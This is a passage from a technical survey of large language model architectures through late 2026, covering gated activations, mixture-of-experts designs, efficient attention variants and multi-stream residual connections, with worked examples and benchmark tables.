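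The BigScience collaboration made the opposite choice for BLOOM, for a reason that turned out to be avoidable. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) describes its tests on models with 1.3 billion parameters. SwiGLU averaged 42.95 on 27 tasks and GELU 42.79, but SwiGLU ran more slowly, so the team chose GELU. Further tests traced most of the slowdown to the reduced width of 5,456. Graphics chips process work in groups of 32, and 5,456 isn't a multiple of 32. The team then recommended SwiGLU for future models. (The same series of tests favored ALiBi over RoPE, by 43.70 to 41.46, which helps explain BLOOM's position encoding and weakens the indirect case for RoPE at that size.)

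Developers fixed this by rounding the width to a convenient number. *TinyLlama* (2024), for example, describes a small open model with a width of 5,632, which is 176 × 32.

### How much SwiGLU owes to Llama

TinyLlama's developers wrote that they followed Llama in adopting SwiGLU, and they also took pre-norm and RMSNorm from Llama. Zhao and colleagues' Llama 2-style baseline has the same model width (2,048) and feed-forward width (5,632) as TinyLlama. Because developers copied the whole design, SwiGLU could reach many models whose developers had never compared it with an alternative.

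The measured benefit of gating probably explains why developers wanted a gate, and Llama's influence explains only why so many chose Swish for it. Google's T5 v1.1 and Gemma models use GeGLU, which has a GELU gate, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026). GeGLU and SwiGLU performed almost equally in Shazeer's experiment, and Tencent's researchers also found no clear difference in performance between them.

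Researchers are still trying other gates. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists several recent proposals and tests a gate that closes again for large positive inputs, whereas Swish keeps growing.

### Squared ReLU, the simpler rival

So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, used an evolutionary search to look for a more efficient transformer. Their software started from copies of the standard design, made random changes to the underlying program and kept the versions that learned best within a fixed training budget. After about 25,000 candidates, the most effective change it had found was to square the output of ReLU:

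FFN(x) = (ReLU(xW₁))² W₂

This layer has only two matrices, so it can keep its full width. It is closely related to a gated layer. If W and V are identical in a layer with a ReLU gate, each hidden value z becomes max(z, 0) × z, which equals max(z, 0)².

Shazeer was also one of Primer's developers, who found that squared ReLU beat SwiGLU in their tests. At 537 million parameters, the full Primer design, which also adds short convolutions to attention, reached the same perplexity as a strong SwiGLU baseline in about half the chip time (8,300 hours versus 16,500). The developers warned that such ratios can mislead, because any rival looks efficient against a baseline that keeps training long after it has nearly stopped improving. In a brief test on encoder-decoder models, Primer was no better than the SwiGLU baseline. In Tencent's comparison, squared ReLU scored slightly above SwiGLU, but not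 by enough to pass the corrected test.

Few large models are known to use squared ReLU. Zhao and colleagues state that PaLM adopted it, but this appears to be a mistake, since *LLaMA* and *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of model designs, both report that PaLM used SwiGLU. NVIDIA did use squared ReLU in its Nemotron-4 models, the largest of which had 340 billion parameters.

Developers may have found the gain over SwiGLU too small or uncertain to depart from a template that already worked. The difficulty of switching can't explain this limited uptake, because squaring a number takes one line of code.

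### How a mixture of experts works

The router in a mixture of experts multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix to get one score for each of the n feed-forward layers, or experts. It keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights G_i(x). The output is

y = Σ G_i(x) E_i(x), with the sum over the k chosen experts

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Suppose that four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and that k is 2. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, and the model doesn't run the other two experts at all.

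The number of parameters can therefore grow much faster than the computation per token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows by how much. Each of its experts is a gated layer with a model width of 7,168 and a hidden width of 2,048:

3 × 7,168 × 2,048 ≈ 44 million parameters

Each expert layer has 256 experts that the router can choose and one shared expert that processes every token, for a total of about 11.3 billion parameters. Each token uses 8 routed experts and the shared one, or about 0.4 billion parameters. The 58 expert layers together hold about 656 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 23 billion. The rest of the model brings the totals to 671 billion parameters stored and 37 billion used per token.

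*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) first showed that mixtures of experts could work for language at a large scale. It placed the experts between two LSTM layers, since the transformer didn't exist yet. With roughly the same computation per word, a model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity than models that didn't select experts for each word.

Another of their models slightly beat the best published result after the same number of passes through the data, with about 17 times fewer operations per word. But it used only about 8 times fewer chip-hours, partly because the operation count leaves out the output layer. The chips also ran less efficiently, at 0.74 trillion operations per second compared with 1.09 trillion for the earlier model.

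### Three costs: balance, communication and memory

A router tends to overuse a few experts. An expert that does well early in training receives more tokens, so it learns faster and receives still more. Shazeer and colleagues discouraged this by adding a penalty to the loss:

penalty = w × (standard deviation of importance / mean importance)²

An expert's importance is the sum of its router weights over a batch of tokens, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term is 0.375 if four experts have importance 4, 2, 1 and 1, and zero if all four have importance 2. Two experts can have equal importance even if one receives a few tokens with large weights and the other receives many tokens with small ones, so another penalty evened out the number of tokens per expert. Strong penalties can push tokens toward experts that suit them less well.

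Even when tokens are divided evenly among experts, each expert receives few of them. If b tokens each use k of n experts, an expert receives about kb/n tokens, or about 146 when 8,192 tokens each use 16 of 896 experts. This makes chips less efficient, because they work efficiently when they apply the same weights to many tokens at once. Shazeer and colleagues solved this by keeping each expert on one chip and sending it tokens from all the other chips.

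The tokens must then travel across the network. The ratio of an expert's calculations to the numbers it receives and returns equals its hidden width, so wide experts make better use of a slow network. The 2017 team noted that graphics chips could calculate thousands of times faster than exchange data. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless uses narrow experts, a quarter as wide as those in Meta's Llama 4, so communication matters more for it.

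Some newer models compress each token's vector before sending it to the routed experts, a method called LatentMoE. Raschka lists a Meta model from October 2026 that cuts the vector from 8,192 numbers to 4,096, and an NVIDIA model that cuts it from 4,096 to 1,024.

Even with compression, a model has to store every expert. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights occupy about 5.56 terabytes, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article in the Chinese financial publication 华尔街见闻. Storing them takes about 70 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, while an ordinary model with 104 billion parameters would fit on three. Training also requires storing gradients and intermediate results, which brings the total to tens of terabytes.

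### Why wide use took eight years

Laboratories rarely explain why they wait, so any account of the delay is partly inference. Google removed several obstacles for itself early on. In 2020 its GShard software split a 600-billion-parameter translation transformer across 2,048 of Google's own chips. In January 2021 the Switch Transformer reduced communication by sending each token to only one expert, and it calculated the router's scores at higher precision to keep training stable. Google reported pretraining up to seven times as fast as a standard T5 model with the same computing resources.

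Most other developers lacked Google's chips and software, so they faced a much higher switching cost. Suppose a mixture of experts has a compute multiplier of 2, building the software costs $50 million, and the added risk of failure costs another $30 million on average. A laboratory planning a $500 million run would save $250 million and come out $170 million ahead. One planning a $5 million run would save $2.5 million, far less than the software would cost. These invented figures show why a change that brings a large gain can spread more slowly than one that brings a small gain but costs almost nothing to adopt.

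Memory also mattered to people who wanted to run models themselves. Meta designed Llama to be cheap to run, and pointed out that the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single graphics chip. A mixture of experts with the same computation per token would have needed much more memory. The design that was widely copied in 2023 was therefore dense, meaning it used all its parameters for every token.

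Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, made mixtures of experts easier to try. It used 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters for each token, and Mistral reported that it matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most benchmarks. Mistral published the weights and contributed code to vLLM, a popular program for running models, so that others could run it efficiently.

DeepSeek-V3 then provided evidence at a much larger size. Raschka notes that at launch it outperformed Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 while using about an eleventh as many parameters per token. DeepSeek largely replaced the balancing penalty with a small adjustment to each expert's score, which rises when the expert receives too few tokens and falls when it receives too many. To help it train on chips with restricted network speed, DeepSeek also limited how many machines each token could be sent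 to and overlapped communication with calculation.

Other developers soon built on this design. Meta switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025, and Raschka found the larger version very similar to DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot also started from a similar architecture, but *Kimi K2* (2025) attributes the final design to scaling experiments. According to jianyuh's *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), these showed that adding experts at fixed compute consistently lowered the loss. Moonshot therefore used 384 experts instead of DeepSeek-V3's 256. *Kimi K2* reports that the model was then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jump in the loss, which suggests that instability was no longer a serious obstacle.

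Governments have also paid for such models. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of experts from a South Korean government project, with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active. The model uses DeepSeek's compressed form of attention, and the report cites Moonshot's experiments for some of the other design choices. By then DeepSeek-V3 and its successors had largely replaced Llama as the template for large open models.

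### Experts in late 2026

The share of parameters that a large model uses for each token has fallen sharply since Mixtral.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion (28%) | 2 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 8 of 256 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion (3.1%) | 8 of 384 |
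| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion (3.7%) | 16 of 896 |
| Aleph Alpha's reasoning model | October 2026 | 78 billion | 3.46 billion (4.4%) | 6 of 384 |
| Meta's multimodal model | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion (5.1%) | 8 of 256 |

On its model card for K3, Kimi reports about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of K2. That figure also includes the effects of new forms of attention and new connections between layers, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of more experts.

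Using so many experts created new problems. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, compressing and expanding the vectors adds matrix multiplications to each expert's path, and at K3's size the values passing through them could grow out of control. Moonshot added a normalization step and replaced SwiGLU with a new gate that limits large values, so the mixture of experts forced a change to the gated activation. Researchers are also still working on how to balance tokens across experts. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (October 2026) examines a difficulty that arises with Muon, a newer training algorithm, and cites other recent work on experts that stop receiving tokens.

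Newcomers can now avoid some of the software work that held back earlier developers. Moonshot released MoonEP, the communication library it had built for K3, together with the model's weights, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026).

Of the 23 cards in Raschka's gallery from October and November 2026, 18 describe mixtures of experts. The other five describe dense models with 1.73 to 33 billion parameters, and every larger model in the group uses experts. Small models are often meant for a laptop, a phone or a single chip, where memory runs out before computing power does. A person running a model at home also can't spread the cost of memory for all the experts over many users, as a company can.

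## Cheaper attention: shared keys, sparse selection and linear layers

A company can use one copy of a model's experts for all its users, but every conversation needs its own key-value cache. As texts grew longer, that cache became one of the main costs of running a model. Most changes to attention since 2023 were designed to shrink the cache or reduce the work of reading it.

### What a long text costs

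Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Every key and every value has 128 numbers of two bytes. The cache for one token is

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

where the first 2 counts keys and values. The model has 32 query heads per layer. If each had its own keys and values, the cache would take 512 KiB per token.

Many models of late 2026 accept 1,048,576 tokens. At that length, a model with Llama 3 8B's shape would need a key-value cache of 128 GiB, or 512 GiB if each query head had its own keys and values, compared with only about 15 GiB for its weights.

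Memory limits how many conversations a server can handle at once. Suppose 256 GiB is free for caches and each conversation is 131,072 tokens long. The server can hold 4 conversations if the cache takes 512 KiB per token, and 16 if it takes 128 KiB. A large cache also slows the model down, because standard attention reads all of it for every token the model generates.

### Sharing keys between heads

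In 2019 Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which all of a layer's query heads share one key and one value per token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) found that this could lower quality and make training unstable. It proposed grouped-query attention as a compromise, in which each group of query heads shares a key and a value. Each layer of Llama 3 8B has eight groups of four query heads.

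Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert an existing model. They averaged the key matrices of all the heads in each group, did the same for the value matrices, and continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps. For T5 XXL, the largest model they tested, this took about 600 chip-days.

| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| T5 XXL, separate keys and values | 1.51 seconds | 47.2 |
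| T5 XXL, converted to eight groups | 0.28 seconds | 47.1 |
| T5 XXL, converted to one shared head | 0.24 seconds | 46.6 |
| T5 Large, separate keys and values | 0.37 seconds | 46.0 |

With eight groups, the model ran more than five times as fast and scored 0.1 points lower. The converted model also ran faster and scored higher than the much smaller T5 Large. But Ainslie and colleagues didn't train a grouped model of this size from scratch, so we can't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of conversion. Their inputs were no longer than 2,048 tokens, too short to reveal the loss on long texts that Bertsch and colleagues later measured.

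Meta used grouped-query attention in its largest Llama 2 model two months after the paper came out. The change was easy to make, and its benefit was obvious to anyone who ran the model.

### Compressing keys and values

DeepSeek introduced a different saving in 2024, multi-head latent attention or MLA. Each layer compresses a token's vector x into a short vector c and stores only that. Every head h has its own matrices for expanding c into a key and a value:

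c = Wx, k_h = A_h c, v_h = B_h c

The model doesn't need to rebuild the keys, because q · (A_h c) equals (A_hᵀ q) · c. It can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored c. Rotary embeddings would prevent this by putting a different rotation between q and A_h at each position. DeepSeek solved this by storing a small extra key that carries the rotation and that all heads share.

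In DeepSeek-V3, c has 512 numbers and the extra key has 64. Over 61 layers, the cache takes 61 × 576 × 2 bytes, or 68.6 KiB, per token. Separate keys and values for all 128 heads would take about 3.8 MiB. DeepSeek's own tests in 2024 found that MLA also scored higher than attention with separate heads, so the company could shrink the cache without accepting a worse model.

MLA takes more work to implement than grouped-query attention, and the work is easier to justify for a large model. In March 2026, the Indian company Sarvam released a 30-billion-parameter model that uses grouped-query attention and a 105-billion-parameter model that uses MLA.

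### Reading only part of the text

With sliding-window attention, each layer can pass information along by up to one more window, so a token can still receive information from outside its own window, though that information may fade on the way. Most developers therefore mix these local layers with a few global ones. According to *HySparse* (2026), the windows can be as small as 128 tokens, which makes the local layers' cache negligible.

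*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) compares how fast models generate cache data while reading a 32,000-token prompt. MiniMax-M2.5, which has full attention in every layer, produced 59.9 gigabits per second. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has mostly local layers, produced 4.7. The difference matters to companies that process prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another, because they have to send the cache from the first group to the second.

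A sliding window ignores distant tokens whatever they contain. DeepSeek Sparse Attention instead chooses tokens by content. A small component called an indexer scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s)), with the sum over the indexer's heads j

The main attention layer then reads only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is one in 64 at position 131,072. The indexer still scores every token, so its work grows with the square of the text's length, but it has few heads and can run at low precision.

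*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek converted an existing model in two stages. DeepSeek first froze the model and trained only the indexer to match the attention weights, using 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on the selection and trained the model and indexer together on 943.7 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek found no substantial loss on short or long tasks, and users of a public comparison site rated the old and new models about equally. In one outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. The sparse model had a slight advantage in the comparison because it had been trained on almost a trillion more tokens, but there is no sign that reading fewer tokens did serious harm.

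Z.ai adopted both MLA and the sparse selection in GLM-5 in February 2026. In June it reduced the indexer's computation by reusing each selection in the next three layers. Sparse selection doesn't shrink the cache, because a token the model skips now may be important later.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size state

Linear attention does away with the growing cache. Standard attention weighs a value by exp(q · k), so it has to keep every key. If a product φ(q) · φ(k) replaces the exponential, where φ is some simple function, the layer can add everything up in advance:

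Σ (φ(q) · φ(k_i)) v_i = S φ(q), where S = Σ v_i φ(k_i)ᵀ

The state is the matrix S, which stays the same size as each new token adds one term to it. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, each linear head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. That is as many numbers as one head's keys and values for 64 tokens.

The saving comes at the expense of exact recall. Suppose φ changes nothing, keys have two numbers and values have one. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 5, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 10. The state is

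5 × (1, 0) + 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8)

Reading with the first key gives 11 instead of 5, because the keys overlap and the result includes some of the second value. Only perpendicular keys avoid this, and a 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 of them. A standard cache stores the two values separately, so a query that matches one key much better than the other can recover that key's value almost perfectly.

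Newer designs manage the limited space better. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, write several of them in a common form:

| Layer | Update to the state |
|---|---|
| Lightning Attention | S ← γS + v kᵀ, with a fixed γ for each head |
| Mamba-2 | S ← γ_t S + v kᵀ, with γ_t depending on the current token |
| Gated DeltaNet | S ← α_t S(I − β_t k kᵀ) + β_t v kᵀ |

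Here γ and α are numbers below 1 that make old information fade. Mamba-2 is a state-space layer, a type developed from equations for systems that change over time. Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the state already holds for a key, then writes only the correction. In the example, with α and β set to 1, looking up the second key returns 3, so the layer writes 7 instead of 10. The second value comes back correctly as 10, but the first comes back as 9.2, which is closer than 11 but still wrong.

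Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each dimension of the key its own rate of forgetting, so a layer can keep some kinds of information while clearing others (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026).

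### Why the first approximations faded

Researchers proposed many more efficient forms of attention around 2020. Linformer compressed the keys and values of a whole text into a fixed number of summary vectors. It was awkward to use in a model that generates one token at a time, because the summaries mix earlier tokens with later ones. Performer used random functions for φ to approximate the exponential. Neither became a standard part of large language models.

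Early approximations of attention addressed a cost that was still small. For a transformer of width d reading L tokens, comparing queries with keys and averaging the values takes roughly L/(12d) as much arithmetic as the matrix multiplications in the rest of the model. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and read at most 2,048 tokens, which gives 1.4%, assuming full attention in every layer, so even a perfect approximation could have saved little computation. With a million tokens at the same width, attention would take about seven times as much arithmetic as those matrix multiplications.

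Memory was a more serious problem, and FlashAttention largely solved it in 2022. Older software wrote out a complete table of attention scores. For 8,192 tokens, one head has 67 million scores, and a layer with 32 heads needs 4 GiB to hold them at two bytes each. FlashAttention exploits the fact that the output is a ratio of two sums:

output = Σ exp(s_j) v_j / Σ exp(s_j)

The program loads a block of keys and values into the chip's fast memory, adds their contribution to both sums and moves to the next block, rescaling as it goes to keep the numbers in range. Because it never stores the full table, its memory use grows in proportion to the text's length, though the computing time still grows with the square of that length, as *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes.

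FlashAttention is a kernel, so developers could use it without changing their models, and it gives the same result as standard attention apart from rounding. An approximation had to improve on FlashAttention by enough to justify a loss of quality, usually with slower code. Linear attention now becomes faster than standard attention at about 8,000 tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). Few models could process inputs that long in 2020.

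### MiniMax changes its mind twice

The Chinese company MiniMax was among the first to use linear attention in a very large model. MiniMax-Text-01, released in January 2025, had seven Lightning Attention layers for every full-attention layer. In June, MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model built on the same design. M1 could process a million tokens of input, and MiniMax estimated that it needed about a quarter as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

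In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led its pretraining, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had matched full attention on the benchmarks MiniMax used during development, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at reasoning that combines several pieces of information. MiniMax then designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to pass them, but couldn't be sure the tests would predict performance in an even larger model.

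The rest of Sun's reasons concerned software. M1 had run into serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning, and linear attention was more sensitive to precision. Linear attention also made two common ways to save money harder to use. Prefix caching reuses the stored keys and values when many requests begin with the same text. A program can cut a normal cache at any token, but a linear state summarizes the text only up to the point where it was saved. Speculative decoding lets a small model guess several tokens for the large one to check, and after a wrong guess the system has to restore an earlier state.

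MiniMax had also tried to convert M2 to a mixture of sliding-window and full attention, with up to trillions of tokens of further training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) includes these results:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
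| Translating from a rare language using material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |

A developer who tested only short texts would have seen no difference. Sun thought that the attention heads that retrieve distant information form early in pretraining, and that later training can hardly move them into the layers that still attend to the whole text.

These figures are good evidence against that conversion, but weaker evidence against efficient attention in general. MiniMax published no comparable table for its linear layers, and it didn't train the sliding-window version from scratch. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, adds that the caching and precision problems come from current implementations, which engineers may be able to fix.

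Other developers took the decision seriously anyway. Torsten Scholak, whose team was working on hybrids, wrote in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) that he worried that week about wasting a lot of computing power on a dead end. A rival's public success or failure can influence whether other developers adopt a design.

MiniMax returned to more efficient attention in June 2026 with M3, this time choosing sparse selection instead of linear layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small index scores the blocks, and each group of query heads reads 16 of them, the current block and the 15 others with the highest scores. Each group therefore reads 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek's method, but whole blocks are quicker to fetch from memory than scattered tokens. The method also works with ordinary grouped-query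 attention, and the team chose it partly to reuse existing software and hardware. Prefix caching poses no special problem, since the model stores separate keys and values for every token.

For a text of N tokens, the arithmetic in one layer of their test model is

Full attention: 16,384 N²
Sparse attention: 512 N² + 67,108,864 N

if the index vectors have 128 numbers. At 1,048,576 tokens the ratio is 28.4, which matches the published figure. It can never exceed 32, because the index still has to scan the whole text. The measured gains were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing, since selecting and collecting blocks also takes time.

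Lai and colleagues tested sparse attention in models with 109 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. A model trained with sparse attention from scratch did about as well as one with full attention, scoring 67.2 against 67.0 on MMLU and 77.5 against 75.0 on retrieval from 32,000 tokens. They also converted a full-attention model to sparse attention for the last 400 billion of its 3 trillion training tokens. It lost 3.1 points on a coding test and 2.5 on a mathematics test, but after further training on long texts it matched full attention on retrieval from 128,000 tokens. M3 kept full attention in its first three layers, while its successor M3.1-Flash, released in October, uses sparse attention in all 60 layers.

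### Qwen and Kimi choose hybrids

Alibaba and Moonshot moved toward linear attention just as MiniMax was leaving it. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, as an alternative to its main Qwen3 models. When Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026 with the same mixture, Raschka concluded that Alibaba had adopted the design for its main line.

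Moonshot published *Kimi Linear* in October 2025, within days of MiniMax's explanation. The paper presented a hybrid of KDA and MLA as the first linear design to beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. It also reported that at a million tokens the hybrid could generate text up to six times as fast as a model with only MLA. Moonshot then used KDA in Kimi K3, which has 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, and wrote its own kernels to make KDA fast.

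The effect on memory is large. These figures come from Raschka's gallery, except those for Llama, and leave out the fixed-size states:

| Model | Parameters | Attention | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B's shape, separate heads | 8 billion | Full | 512 GiB |
| Llama 3 8B's shape, eight groups | 8 billion | Full | 128 GiB |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | Sparse in 57 of 60 layers | 120 GiB |
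| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | MLA with sparse selection | 93 GiB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 69 linear layers, 24 MLA | 27 GiB |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 48 Mamba-2 layers, 12 grouped-query | 12 GiB |

Two design differences may explain why hybrids worked for Moonshot and not for MiniMax. MiniMax's linear layers use Lightning Attention, which decays stored information at a fixed rate and can't correct it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has a larger share of attention layers, about one in four instead of one in eight. Neither explanation is certain, since no public experiment compares the two designs at full size.

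A smaller experiment suggests that hybrids depend mainly on their full-attention layers to handle long texts. Qiao and colleagues trained six hybrids with up to about 200 million parameters, each with full attention in half its layers. Predictions on long documents barely changed when they limited the linear or local layers to about 2,048 tokens, but became much worse when they limited the full-attention layers instead. After enough training, the hybrids also performed similarly, whichever type of linear or local layer they used.

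The choice of efficient layer did affect how fast the models learned to retrieve distant information. They learned more slowly with a window of 2,048 tokens than with one of 128, probably because the larger window already covers most of the information a model needs, so learning to look farther improves its predictions less. Developers can therefore greatly reduce the compute used by the efficient layers as long as some full-attention layers remain. Removing position encoding from the full-attention layers helped further.

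Serving software has also improved since MiniMax's decision. Most serving programs were designed for models in which every layer has a growing cache. *KVBuffer* (2026) describes newer methods that save the linear state at selected points, which makes prefix caching possible for hybrids. Wider use of linear layers gave engineers a reason to do this work.

### What released models use

Raschka's table for December 2026 covers 138 cards. A model can appear in several rows.

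| Mechanism | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query family | 96 | 70% |
| Sliding-window and global layers | 46 | 33% |
| Latent attention (MLA family) | 36 | 26% |
| DeltaNet, Lightning or Kimi Delta hybrids | 23 | 17% |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | 14 | 10% |
| Mamba-style or mLSTM layers | 9 | 7% |
| Separate keys and values for every head | 4 | 3% |
| No attention | 1 | 1% |

Of the 138 models, 132 use either grouped-query or latent attention, and none is listed under both. The four models with separate keys and values, including GPT-2, have at most 7 billion parameters each. Five more models use sparse selection methods from MiniMax, Alibaba, Meituan and StepFun.

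The rows for delta hybrids and Mamba-style layers also have no models in common, so together they contain 32 models with fixed-size states. Of these, 31 also have attention layers. The exception is xLSTM 7B, whose mLSTM layers are a modern relative of the LSTM. Developers have adopted linear layers alongside attention but have rarely released models without attention.

Full attention in every layer has become unusual. Of the 23 cards for October and November 2026, only two describe models in which every layer attends to the whole text. One is a research model for studying data, and the other is the Llama-style coding model from October.

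### Serving cost and the option to convert

Serving cost explains why these changes succeeded and when. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on serving a model, attention to long texts accounts for 30% of that, and a new layer halves it. The company saves $150 million. If the layer is slightly worse, with a compute multiplier of 0.97, it wastes about $15 million of a $500 million training run. After spending another $30 million on conversion and $50 million on new software, the company still gains about $55 million. If attention accounted for only 1% of serving cost, as it might with short texts, the same change would lose about $90 million. These figures are invented, but they show how a change that looks pointless in a test on 1,024-token texts can become worthwhile once customers send whole code repositories.

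Conversion lowers the risk because the developer starts from a working model and can abandon the attempt at a fraction of the cost of a full run. It seems to succeed most easily when the new layer still computes attention the old way, but on fewer keys or tokens. Ainslie and colleagues needed 5% of the original training for conversion, and DeepSeek needed about 6%.

Converting a whole model to linear attention has gone much worse, at least with little retraining. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, 2026) compared published conversions with letting each token see only the first 4 tokens and a window of recent ones. Llama 3.1 8B originally scored 50.8 on a set of school mathematics problems. A version converted with 40 million tokens of training scored 0.6, while the original model with a 512-token limit scored 49.2 without any training. The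 paper left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, so its results don't count against designs like Kimi K3. They do suggest that developers who want linear layers should plan for them before pretraining or expect to retrain extensively.

Mixing old and new layers lets a developer make both kinds of change in turn. On long texts, a hybrid spends most of its time per token in its remaining full-attention layers, so these are the obvious ones to change next. In November 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 linear layers and converts the 24 MLA layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The conversion lets the model read much less of its cache, but the cache grew from 27 to 33 KiB per token because each converted layer also stores a key for its indexer.

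## Several residual streams: rejected in small tests, used in large models

At the start of 2026, nearly all leading open models still had one residual stream, to which every layer added its output. By November, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and Baidu had all released models that replace this addition. But Zhao and colleagues had poor results with two such replacements in their controlled comparison at Tencent: both lowered the average benchmark score, and one failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

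### How hyper-connections work

A pre-norm model adds every layer's output to the stream with the same weight, and its late layers tend to change the stream very little. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed letting the model learn the weights. Their team at the Chinese company ByteDance copied each token's embedding into n parallel streams, usually four. If X holds the streams as n rows, a layer F updates them by

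X ← M X + w F(r X)

The n reading weights in r combine the streams into one vector for the layer. The n writing weights in w set how much of the layer's output each stream receives. The n × n matrix M mixes the streams. After the last block, the model adds the streams together.

Suppose there are two streams, and one entry has the value 4 in the first and 2 in the second. If both reading weights are 0.5, the layer reads 3. If the rows of M are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), M turns 4 and 2 into 3.8 and 2.2. If the layer outputs 1 and the writing weights are 1 and 0.5, the streams end up at 4.8 and 2.7.

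The layer still processes one vector of the usual width, so four streams add only about 0.2% to the arithmetic of a 1-billion-parameter model and don't enlarge the key-value cache. In the main version, the model adjusts all these weights for each token. Their initial values make the model behave exactly like a pre-norm one at the start of training.

Zhu and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens each:

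| Streams | Validation loss | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | 2.811 | 62.5 |
| 1, with learned weights | 2.819 | 62.3 |
| 2 | 2.802 | 63.0 |
| 4 | 2.781 | 63.8 |
| 8 | 2.778 | 62.8 |

Learned weights didn't help with a single stream, because the model couldn't strengthen its link to one earlier layer without also changing its links to the others. With four streams, the drop in loss corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.24, if loss again falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. At 7 billion parameters, the multiplier was about 1.19. A mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters learned 1.8 times as fast with four streams as with one.

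Zhu and colleagues also tested two older designs with widened streams. Both were ahead of the ordinary model early in training but behind it by the end, so a short run can be misleading about this kind of change.

### Why mixing can become unstable

An ordinary residual stream passes earlier content on unchanged, but hyper-connections multiply it by a new matrix at every layer. If each multiplication enlarges a signal by 10%, the signal is about 300 times as large after 60 multiplications (1.1^60), and if each shrinks it by 10%, less than 0.2% of it remains.

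*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a DeepSeek model with 27 billion parameters. Across the model's 60 layers, arranged in 30 blocks, the combined mixing matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, equivalent to 1.14 times per layer. The loss jumped at around step 12,000 of 50,000. ByteDance had seen no such jumps in its models, which had at most 7 billion parameters.

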